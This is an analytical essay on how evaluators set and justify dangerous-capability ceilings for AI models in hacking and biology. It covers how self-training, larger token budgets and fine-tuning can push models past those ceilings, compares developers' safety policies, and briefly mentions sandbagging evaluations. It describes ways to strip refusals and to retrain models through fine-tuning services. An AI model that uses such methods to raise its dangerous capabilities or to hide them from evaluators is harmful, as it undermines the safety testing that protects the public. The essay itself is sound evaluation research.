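The comparison with o3 is now out of date. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra, a closed model, was the company's first to reach "Critical" in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without step-by-step human guidance.

Open-weight models have also improved. In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on short hacking tasks and long simulated attacks. According to The Decoder, AISI estimates that such models trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average lag of four months across many kinds of benchmark. If the lag in hacking holds, an open-weight model could match Astra between January and April 2027.

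NIST, the US standards agency, reports that Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model, scored 32% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models. The government testers judged that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

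These published scores compare models with one another and do not measure how much capability an attacker could add by fine-tuning. No laboratory or government institute appears to have published a test like OpenAI's on a 2026 open-weight model. The gpt-oss result is a poor substitute, because a model that never completes a simulated attack provides no successes to learn from. Kimi K3 gets about halfway through a long simulated attack, and each completed step could serve as a partial reward, so verifier-based training would have far more reward signal.

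OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss also relied on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what is already available. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small additions could make open-weight models dangerous without any one release standing out. A fine-tuning test that compares a new model only with its rivals would miss this, because the rivals improve too.

### How much later elicitation has added

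Davidson, Denain and colleagues made the best-known early estimate of how far models improve after their initial training. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. If a model scores 60% with a new tool, and a model without the tool would need five times as much training compute to reach the same score, the compute-equivalent gain is 5.

Most of the reviewed methods improved models by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and some by more than a twentyfold increase would have. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% as much computation as the original training. In one method, a form of verifier-based self-training, Haluptzok and colleagues had models write programming puzzles and solutions, kept the solutions that passed an automatic check, and fine-tuned the models on them. The smallest model improved more than it would have with 22 times as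 much training computation, though the fine-tuning used only about 0.04% as much computation as the original training.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson, Denain and colleagues ran no experiments, and some of their estimates were implausibly high, including one of 1,200,000 for combining specialised training data with majority voting in mathematics. The gains were also often specific to one kind of task. Training a model to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 on that skill but none on many other language benchmarks. Developers now build step-by-step reasoning, tool use and instruction following into their models before release, so outsiders can no longer be the first to add them.

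The most informative recent measurements come from giving models more computation while they work on a task. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and the security company Irregular, allowed agents up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Attempts at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

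AISI's follow-up, *More compute, more capability*, expressed the effect as the length of hacking task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, this length rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. AISI had previously estimated that it doubled every 4.7 months at the lower budget. At that rate, the sevenfold rise is equivalent to about 13 months of progress, with no change to the models' weights.

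The size of the gap depends on task length. Tasks that take people longer also require more tokens, so a fixed budget cuts off the longest ones first. One of AISI's simulated network attacks would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance on AISI's simulated attacks on a corporate network and an industrial control system rose with the logarithm of the budget throughout the range tested.

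Newer models gain more from larger inference budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, concludes that a fixed budget can increasingly understate what models can do as they advance. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) varied the scaffold on a benchmark of general assistant tasks and similarly found that the elicitation gap did not reliably shrink in more capable models. Among Anthropic's models, the gap grew at the harder level.

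Models can also write scaffolds for themselves. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), these scaffolds raised scores by 0.17 on one platform, compared with 0.31 for scaffolds written by stronger models. The tasks tested reasoning about other people's beliefs, and the best scaffolds exploited regularities in the benchmark, so the gains may not carry over to dangerous tasks.

None of these measurements involved self-training, but they affect how much self-training could surprise evaluators. An evaluator who stops a hacking agent at 2.5 million tokens may already be greatly underestimating what an attacker could achieve with more tokens. Self-training might make that underestimate worse, or it might mainly let the model reach the same results with fewer tokens. Testing the original and retrained models at several token budgets would show which.

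### Checking success

Self-training is easiest to apply to hacking because success is usually obvious. As Wei and colleagues point out, an attacker knows that an attempt has worked when a message decrypts correctly or the target reveals restricted data. A verifier based on such signals takes almost no effort to build and gives better results than label-free methods, so an attacker has little reason to limit training to those methods.

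Label-free training could still help at the start of verifier-based training. If a model almost never succeeds, a verifier has almost no correct attempts to select. Many hacking exercises involve writing code, so simple self-distillation on programming tasks might raise the success rate enough for verifier-based training to begin. Nobody appears to have tested this combination, and the models that would benefit most are probably those whose developers have done little training of this kind.

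Laboratory work offers no such check, because a protocol that looks right can still fail at the bench. A novice would therefore have more use for a label-free method in biology than in hacking, but the model's confidence is also less likely to be a good guide in biology. This is because developers can train a model on thousands of programs that they have run, but have far fewer laboratory procedures with known outcomes.

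A similar difference appears when models get more tokens to work with. AISI found that extra tokens helped most where agents could check their work and recover from mistakes, as in programming, hacking and mathematics. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) found that training open models on chemistry data the models had generated themselves brought no consistent uplift.

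Biology has exams with published answers, which an attacker could train on without being an expert. OpenAI used several of them for gpt-oss. But these exams mostly test whether a model can choose or state the right answer, and carrying out an experiment takes more than that. Wallace and colleagues also note that building some of their other datasets required more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

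### Missing knowledge

Self-training can't supply facts that a model never learned. A model may be able to fix an incomplete plan for a software attack by trial and error, because error messages point to the fault. It may not be able to fill in a missing detail in a biological procedure this way, and sharpening can make it more confident in a wrong substitute.

It is hard to know in advance how much relevant knowledge a model lacks. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the training data and roughly halved the amount taken from several biology datasets. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut this way. The tests may have depended more on reasoning than on specialist facts, or the cut may have left most of the relevant knowledge in place, in which case self-training could still draw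 it out.

Wallace and colleagues suggest that training on the documents they had filtered out could add more capability than reinforcement learning did. That threat would differ from self-training because the attacker would have to find and supply the documents. A web browser has a similar effect without training, since it lets the model look up facts missing from its weights.

Models built for biology provide a clearer test of filtering, because developers train them mostly on biological sequences. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering weakened protein models in the intended area and had little effect in other areas, but that fine-tuning might undo the weakening. The threat model in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) includes attackers who fine-tune such a model on public biological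 data. That data comes from outside the model, so restoring an ability with it is not evidence that self-training could do the same.

But filtering does not always remove everything. Scale AI, describing the same research, says that dangerous knowledge can persist in a model's hidden layers, where probing can reveal it. A probe is a small program trained to read information from a model's internal activity. If a probe finds knowledge that the model's outputs don't show, an evaluator has reason to try further training before concluding that the model is safe. Label-free training may not reach that knowledge, because the model might never express it in a sample.

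### Refusals as training data

Self-training can make a model refuse more often. Suppose a model refuses in 60% of its samples, and the program that counts answers treats all refusals as the same answer. With β = 1 in the majority-vote formula, three full updates would raise the refusal rate to 80%, 92% and then 97%.

Refusals give little protection, because an attacker can remove them first. If only some samples are refusals, the attacker can filter out most of them by searching for stock phrases. If nearly all samples are refusals, the attacker can reward compliance, as OpenAI did, or download an "uncensored" version, which other people make for many open-weight models.

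Refusals can, however, mislead an evaluator who tests self-training. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI removed the refusals and trained it further, it scored above the human expert baseline of 20%. An evaluator who applied label-free training to the released model might have seen no improvement on those questions and wrongly concluded that the model could not do better. Hacking exercises would not have caused this problem, because gpt-oss never refused them.

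Evaluators therefore need a starting model that complies. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (SecureBio, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's newest flagship model, including an unreleased variant without biological safeguards. The tests also show how easily refusals can change during development. With the external filters off, an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading the screening meant to catch dangerous orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every such request.

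## How evaluators set ceilings and what they allow for further training

According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, at least twelve AI developers have published safety policies that describe how they test for dangerous capabilities and what they do when a model has them. The leading developers' policies differ on whether testers must fine-tune a model, how capable an attacker they should assume, and how much to allow for later improvements.

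### OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), testers try to get as much out of the model as the attacker in each threat model could. They test a version that almost never refuses, using the most capable settings and the best available scaffolds. The framework calls for fine-tuning "if the weights will be released", but does not require it for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers.

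The thresholds specify attackers' skill but not their budget. In biology, the High threshold covers help for novices. A model reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole process using tools, without human help.

OpenAI regards any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on capability, because scaffolds and other methods keep improving. It takes this uncertainty into account but sets no numerical margin for it. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance to show that a model may have become dangerous. If a model scores below them, the company's Safety Advisory Group can recommend taking no further action, so in practice a lower bound on the model's capability can be used as a ceiling.

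OpenAI tests each new frontier model and tests again after a significant change, such as opening a fine-tuning service or releasing weights. It does not test on a fixed schedule, but it does reassess its tests as elicitation methods change.

When OpenAI fine-tunes one of its models that is below High, the resulting model ordinarily needs no additional safety measures unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. This exemption could matter for self-training. In Apple's experiments, Qwen3-30B-Instruct gained 12.9 points from training on its own unchecked answers, a method few people would expect to produce a large gain.

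These provisions come from version 2 of the framework and may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a new version was under way.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's early policy called for using 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer between a model and the danger threshold. Version 2.0 dropped both numerical rules in October 2024. It instead required testers to match the efforts expected of attackers and estimate informally how further scaling and research would affect the results. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the rules were dropped because specific methods go out of date and the science of evaluation could not support a precise buffer.

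The old elicitation budget would have easily covered self-training. Qwen's developers report pretraining the Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 6.5 × 10²³ operations for Qwen3-30B. If the rule meant 1% of training compute, the budget would have been enough for 14 to 70 runs of simple self-distillation. The sixfold buffer left less room for further training. Most of the methods that Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed in 2023 improved models more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, so one or two of these methods could have used up the buffer.

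Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on December 2. It calls for a strong argument that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For known chemical and biological weapons, the attackers are individuals and relatively small teams who use Anthropic's products or steal the weights. For novel weapons, they include teams with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and the argument must also cover modified weights. Anyone making that argument from a low test score would have to consider fine-tuning, although version 3.4 does not specify whether testers must fine-tune the model. It also sets no amount of elicitation and no numerical margin.

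Anthropic publishes a Risk Report covering all its publicly deployed models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Discovering a better training method does not by itself trigger a new analysis. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so a method that appears just after the date described could go unaddressed for about seven months.

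### Google DeepMind and the European Union

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is built around critical capability levels, at which a model could pose severe risks without added safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations as the core of its risk assessment. The February 2025 version of the framework had testers add scaffolding and other augmentations to a model. They could also test more often if rapid progress made the safety buffer too small.

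Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in April 2026, added tracked capability levels in some subjects. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) describes them as tiers below the critical ones. A lower tier can work somewhat like a safety margin, because a model reaches it sooner. But it does not correct for poor elicitation. If a test understates a model's ability, the model can reach both tiers undetected. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new levels but criticises the framework's reliance on internal judgement.

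In April 2025, Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind acknowledged that there is no clear boundary for how much elicitation is enough. They also warned that testers who fail to cause harm with a model can't assume that an attacker would fail, because the attacker may put in much more effort. To compensate, Google DeepMind gives the red team extra advantages when it tests its safeguards, such as full knowledge of how the safeguards work. Capability testers could gain a similar advantage by training the model on correct answers that an attacker would not have.

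The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) has the most explicit rules on elicitation. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Signatories agree to use state-of-the-art elicitation methods, such as fine-tuning, and to at least match the elicitation that realistic attackers could do. Their safety margins must allow for under-elicitation and for improvements after the assessment, but the code doesn't specify how large the margins should be. They also agree to update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something seriously undermines the case that the risks are acceptable.

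A realistic attacker could easily afford a published training recipe that costs about $2,000, so a signatory that releases a model's weights would struggle to justify leaving self-training out of its tests. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the code, but its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

### What developers have done in practice

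OpenAI's tests have followed its distinction between open and closed weights. Before releasing the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI fine-tuned it on biology and hacking tasks, using correct answers and automatic checks. For the closed-weight GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio's biology tests included a variant without biological safeguards. Testing that variant shows what a user could get by evading the safeguards, but not what further training could add.

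Developers of the strongest models may no longer claim a ceiling. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) states that the model has reached Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework. There is then no ceiling for self-training to disprove, and the case for releasing the model depends on its safeguards and on keeping the weights secure. Ceilings still matter for weaker models, including most open-weight ones, and for subjects in which a strong model has not crossed the threshold.

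A developer may also still claim a ceiling after losing much of its confidence in it. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

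Testing has sometimes fallen short of what the policies required. In an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low and began to track such gaps. Anthropic had not designed one set of evaluations to establish the sixfold buffer, and said it could not predict such a buffer with confidence using its methods.

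The same review describes a trade-off between testing often and testing well. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late because its teams wanted more time to improve their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six. The longer interval gives testers time for a training run, but it also gives outsiders more time to find something the tests missed.

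Google now reports on elicitation in a separate section of its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The report's chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks also covers deliberate underperformance.

### Fixed and changing deployments

To decide how long a ceiling can be trusted, Redwood Research distinguishes fixed deployments, in which the model and its surroundings stay the same, from changing ones. In a fixed deployment, a strong red team can stand in for the attackers. But training methods and scaffolds keep improving, and no red team can represent every researcher who may later work on an open-weight model.

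A developer can account for later improvements by forecasting them or by repeating the tests. In each round of tests, the developer assumes that the deployment and the available methods will stay the same for the next few months. The red team doesn't need to invent anything to keep up with a lone attacker, because both can read the same published research. Repeated testing therefore works for simple self-distillation, which a red team could have tried as soon as Apple published the method, but it works less well for a method that a capable group develops in secret.

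Evaluators need to repeat their tests often enough to keep up with new methods. Testing every six months would be enough if a new attack technique took a year to learn. Simple self-distillation takes a few days at most, so an attacker could use it long before the next scheduled report. Testing in response to important publications, as OpenAI's framework allows, would reduce this delay more than a shorter schedule would, provided someone at the company notices the publication and has the time and hardware to run the tests.

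Forecasting is the only protection against a wrong ceiling once a model's weights are public, so a ceiling used to justify an open release has to allow for methods that do not exist yet. No experiment can measure how much those methods will add, so the developer has to choose a margin based on past gains, which have varied widely between models and tasks.

### Who can self-train a model

Whether an attacker can use self-training depends on their access to the model.

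| Access | Can the attacker self-train the model? | What can the developer do if a later test goes badly? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | No | Add safeguards or withdraw the model |
| Fine-tuning service | Yes, within the limits of the service | Delete dangerous copies or close the service |
| Stolen weights | Yes | Warn others, but not recover the stolen copy |
| Open weights | Yes, and so can anyone else | Warn others and hold back later models |

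With chat access, an attacker can draw many samples and keep one that works, or take a majority vote, but can't train the model to retain either improvement. They could also use the answers to train a different model whose weights they hold. That would raise the second model's capabilities, so that model's evaluators would have to account for it.

Fine-tuning services are the least obvious case. An attacker could carry out simple self-distillation just by collecting a model's answers, with some control over temperature and truncation, and uploading them as training examples. Training on majority votes would also require a service that lets customers define their own rewards.

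Screening the uploaded examples might not prevent this. Apple's training data consisted of answers to ordinary programming exercises, and even a mostly unusable set raised the model's score. A filter for dangerous content would probably let such data through, although the gain in programming skill might also help with hacking. The developer's main advantage is that it hosts every retrained copy, so it can run its dangerous-capability tests on each copy before the customer uses it, or at least on copies trained with unusually large amounts of data.

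Stealing the weights removes that control. A group able to steal weights from a leading developer probably also has the skill to train with correct answers or automatic checks, so an easy label-free method would help it less. Such a method would matter more if the thieves published or sold the weights, because people with much less skill could then use them.

Label-free training matters most with open weights, because anyone who can rent a few GPUs and follow instructions can try it with their own prompts and settings. Most attempts may fail, but the ceiling would be wrong if even one produced a dangerous model that its maker could recognise and share.

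### A model that passes at 42.4%

Suppose a developer applies these rules to a programming test on which a model scoring 50% would count as dangerous. With a five-point safety margin, any model that scores 45% or more fails. In Apple's results, Qwen3-30B-Instruct scored 42.4%, so it would pass. If the developer then released the weights, someone could use simple self-distillation to raise the score to 55.3%, as Apple did.

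The five-point margin was too small for this model. It would have covered the gains in three of the six models Apple tested, but covering all six would have required 12.9 points. The margin also had to allow for measurement error. The test has 131 problems, so the choice of problems alone could give the score a standard error of up to about 4 points, which leaves little room for improvement from training.

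The table shows what further testing could have added. The sampling costs assume 5,000 tokens per answer at $1 per million tokens. The cost of expert solutions assumes 1,000 solutions that take two hours each, at $100 an hour.

| Further test | Score | Approximate extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different temperatures | 43.5% at best | $65 |
| Pass@5 | 53.5% | None, since the ten samples per problem already exist |
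| Pass@256 | Not measured, but at least 53.5% | $170 |
| One label-free training run | 55.3% | $500 to $2,250 |
| One labelled training run | Not measured | $200,000 for expert solutions, plus similar computing costs |

Changing the temperature would not have altered the decision, because 43.5% is still below the 50% ceiling. Pass@5 would have given a warning with no extra work. It shows that an attacker who can check answers and make five attempts is already past 50% without any training. For an attacker who gets only one attempt, it shows that the model can solve enough problems to make training worth testing, but not that training would work. Many models have a high pass@5, so a developer who withheld all of them would hold back some that training could never bring to 50%.

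The label-free run gives the most direct answer and needs only modest resources. The 55.3% came from settings Apple chose using the same test, so a developer's first attempt might do worse. Apple's best run in its shorter search reached 49.7%, and the run on mostly unusable samples reached 48.1%. Both are below 50%, but the model would fail in either case if the developer applied the same five-point margin to the retrained score. The developer should keep a margin there too, since an attacker may find better settings.

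Nobody has published a matching labelled run for this model. The best indication of what such a run might achieve is the developer's reasoning version of the same size, which scored 66.1%, though producing it took far more than one training run. A small labelled run could easily have produced a lower score than self-training did. When Adhinarta and colleagues rewarded three smaller models for passing tests, the models' scores on unseen problems from this benchmark rose by only 2.6 to 4.9 points. Adding the largest of those gains to this model's starting score of 42.4% gives 47.3%. However, Adhinarta and colleagues trained on about half of the benchmark's problems, while Apple used 10,000 problems, so the comparison reflects the size of the training set more than the value of labels.

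In a subject such as biology, expert solutions would account for most of the cost of a labelled run. In programming, existing test suites could replace them, so labelled and label-free training would cost roughly the same. A sensible order would be to check pass@5 first, do a label-free run if the result is anywhere near the threshold, and pay for expert solutions only if the decision is still unclear.

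How the developer should use these results depends on how people can access the model. If it were available only through chat, nobody outside the company could retrain it, and 42.4% would remain a fair estimate for a single attempt. The developer would still have to consider attackers who make several attempts, but it could release the model and test it again later. With open weights, it has to decide before the release whether 55.3% would be acceptable.

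### Does training with labels already cover self-training?

A developer might object that label-free tests are unnecessary once evaluators have trained the model on correct answers and found no dangerous ability. On this view, serious attackers will use the strongest method they can, and correct answers give a model more information than its own guesses do, so the evaluators have already covered anything that label-free training could achieve.

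Good evidence supports this objection in mathematics and programming. Shao and colleagues found that training on correct answers beat training on majority votes by 2 points, and Zhao and colleagues found that it beat training on self-certainty by 2 to 3 points. The objection is also strong for hacking, where evaluators and attackers can both use captured flags to check success. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss for hacking is therefore more informative than a label-free run would have been.

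The objection assumes that evaluators have plenty of good labels for tasks close to the dangerous one. In biology they often don't, and a model trained on exam questions could get better at choosing answers without getting better at planning an experiment. An attacker could self-train the model directly on planning, since self-training requires only prompts.

Poor labels can also hide ability. In the password-locking experiments by Greenblatt and colleagues, training on demonstrations from a weaker model often left the locked models far below their real level. Human demonstrations can have the same effect when a model's best approach differs from a person's. Redwood Research gives the example of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which AI agents check their scores about eight times as often as human experts do. Training such an agent to copy a person could make it worse. Training it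 on its own attempts would preserve its way of working, but also its mistakes if the attempts weren't checked for success.

Training with labels can improve a model less than label-free training does outside the subject it trains on. Zhao and colleagues trained one small model only on mathematics, and the version trained on self-certainty did better at programming than the version trained on correct answers. The result may not hold for larger models, but it shows that a labelled run in one subject is not a safe upper bound for a label-free run when the test is in another subject.

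An evaluator without labels also needs a way to tell whether a label-free run helped, since the run is of little use otherwise. Measuring the effect takes far fewer expert judgements than creating a training set. Suppose experts grade 100 laboratory plans from the original model and 100 from the retrained one, without knowing which model produced each plan. At an hour per plan and $150 an hour, this would cost $30,000. With about half of the plans acceptable, the comparison would reliably detect an improvement of around 20 percentage points but would usually miss one of 5 points. Experts can also be wrong about whether a plan would work in a laboratory.

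Label-free tests are therefore least precise in the subjects where evaluators need them most. Label-free self-training may also work least well in those subjects, since the model's confidence is probably a poorer guide there. A large hidden gain is thus less likely in biology than in programming, but a labelled run on exam questions cannot rule it out.
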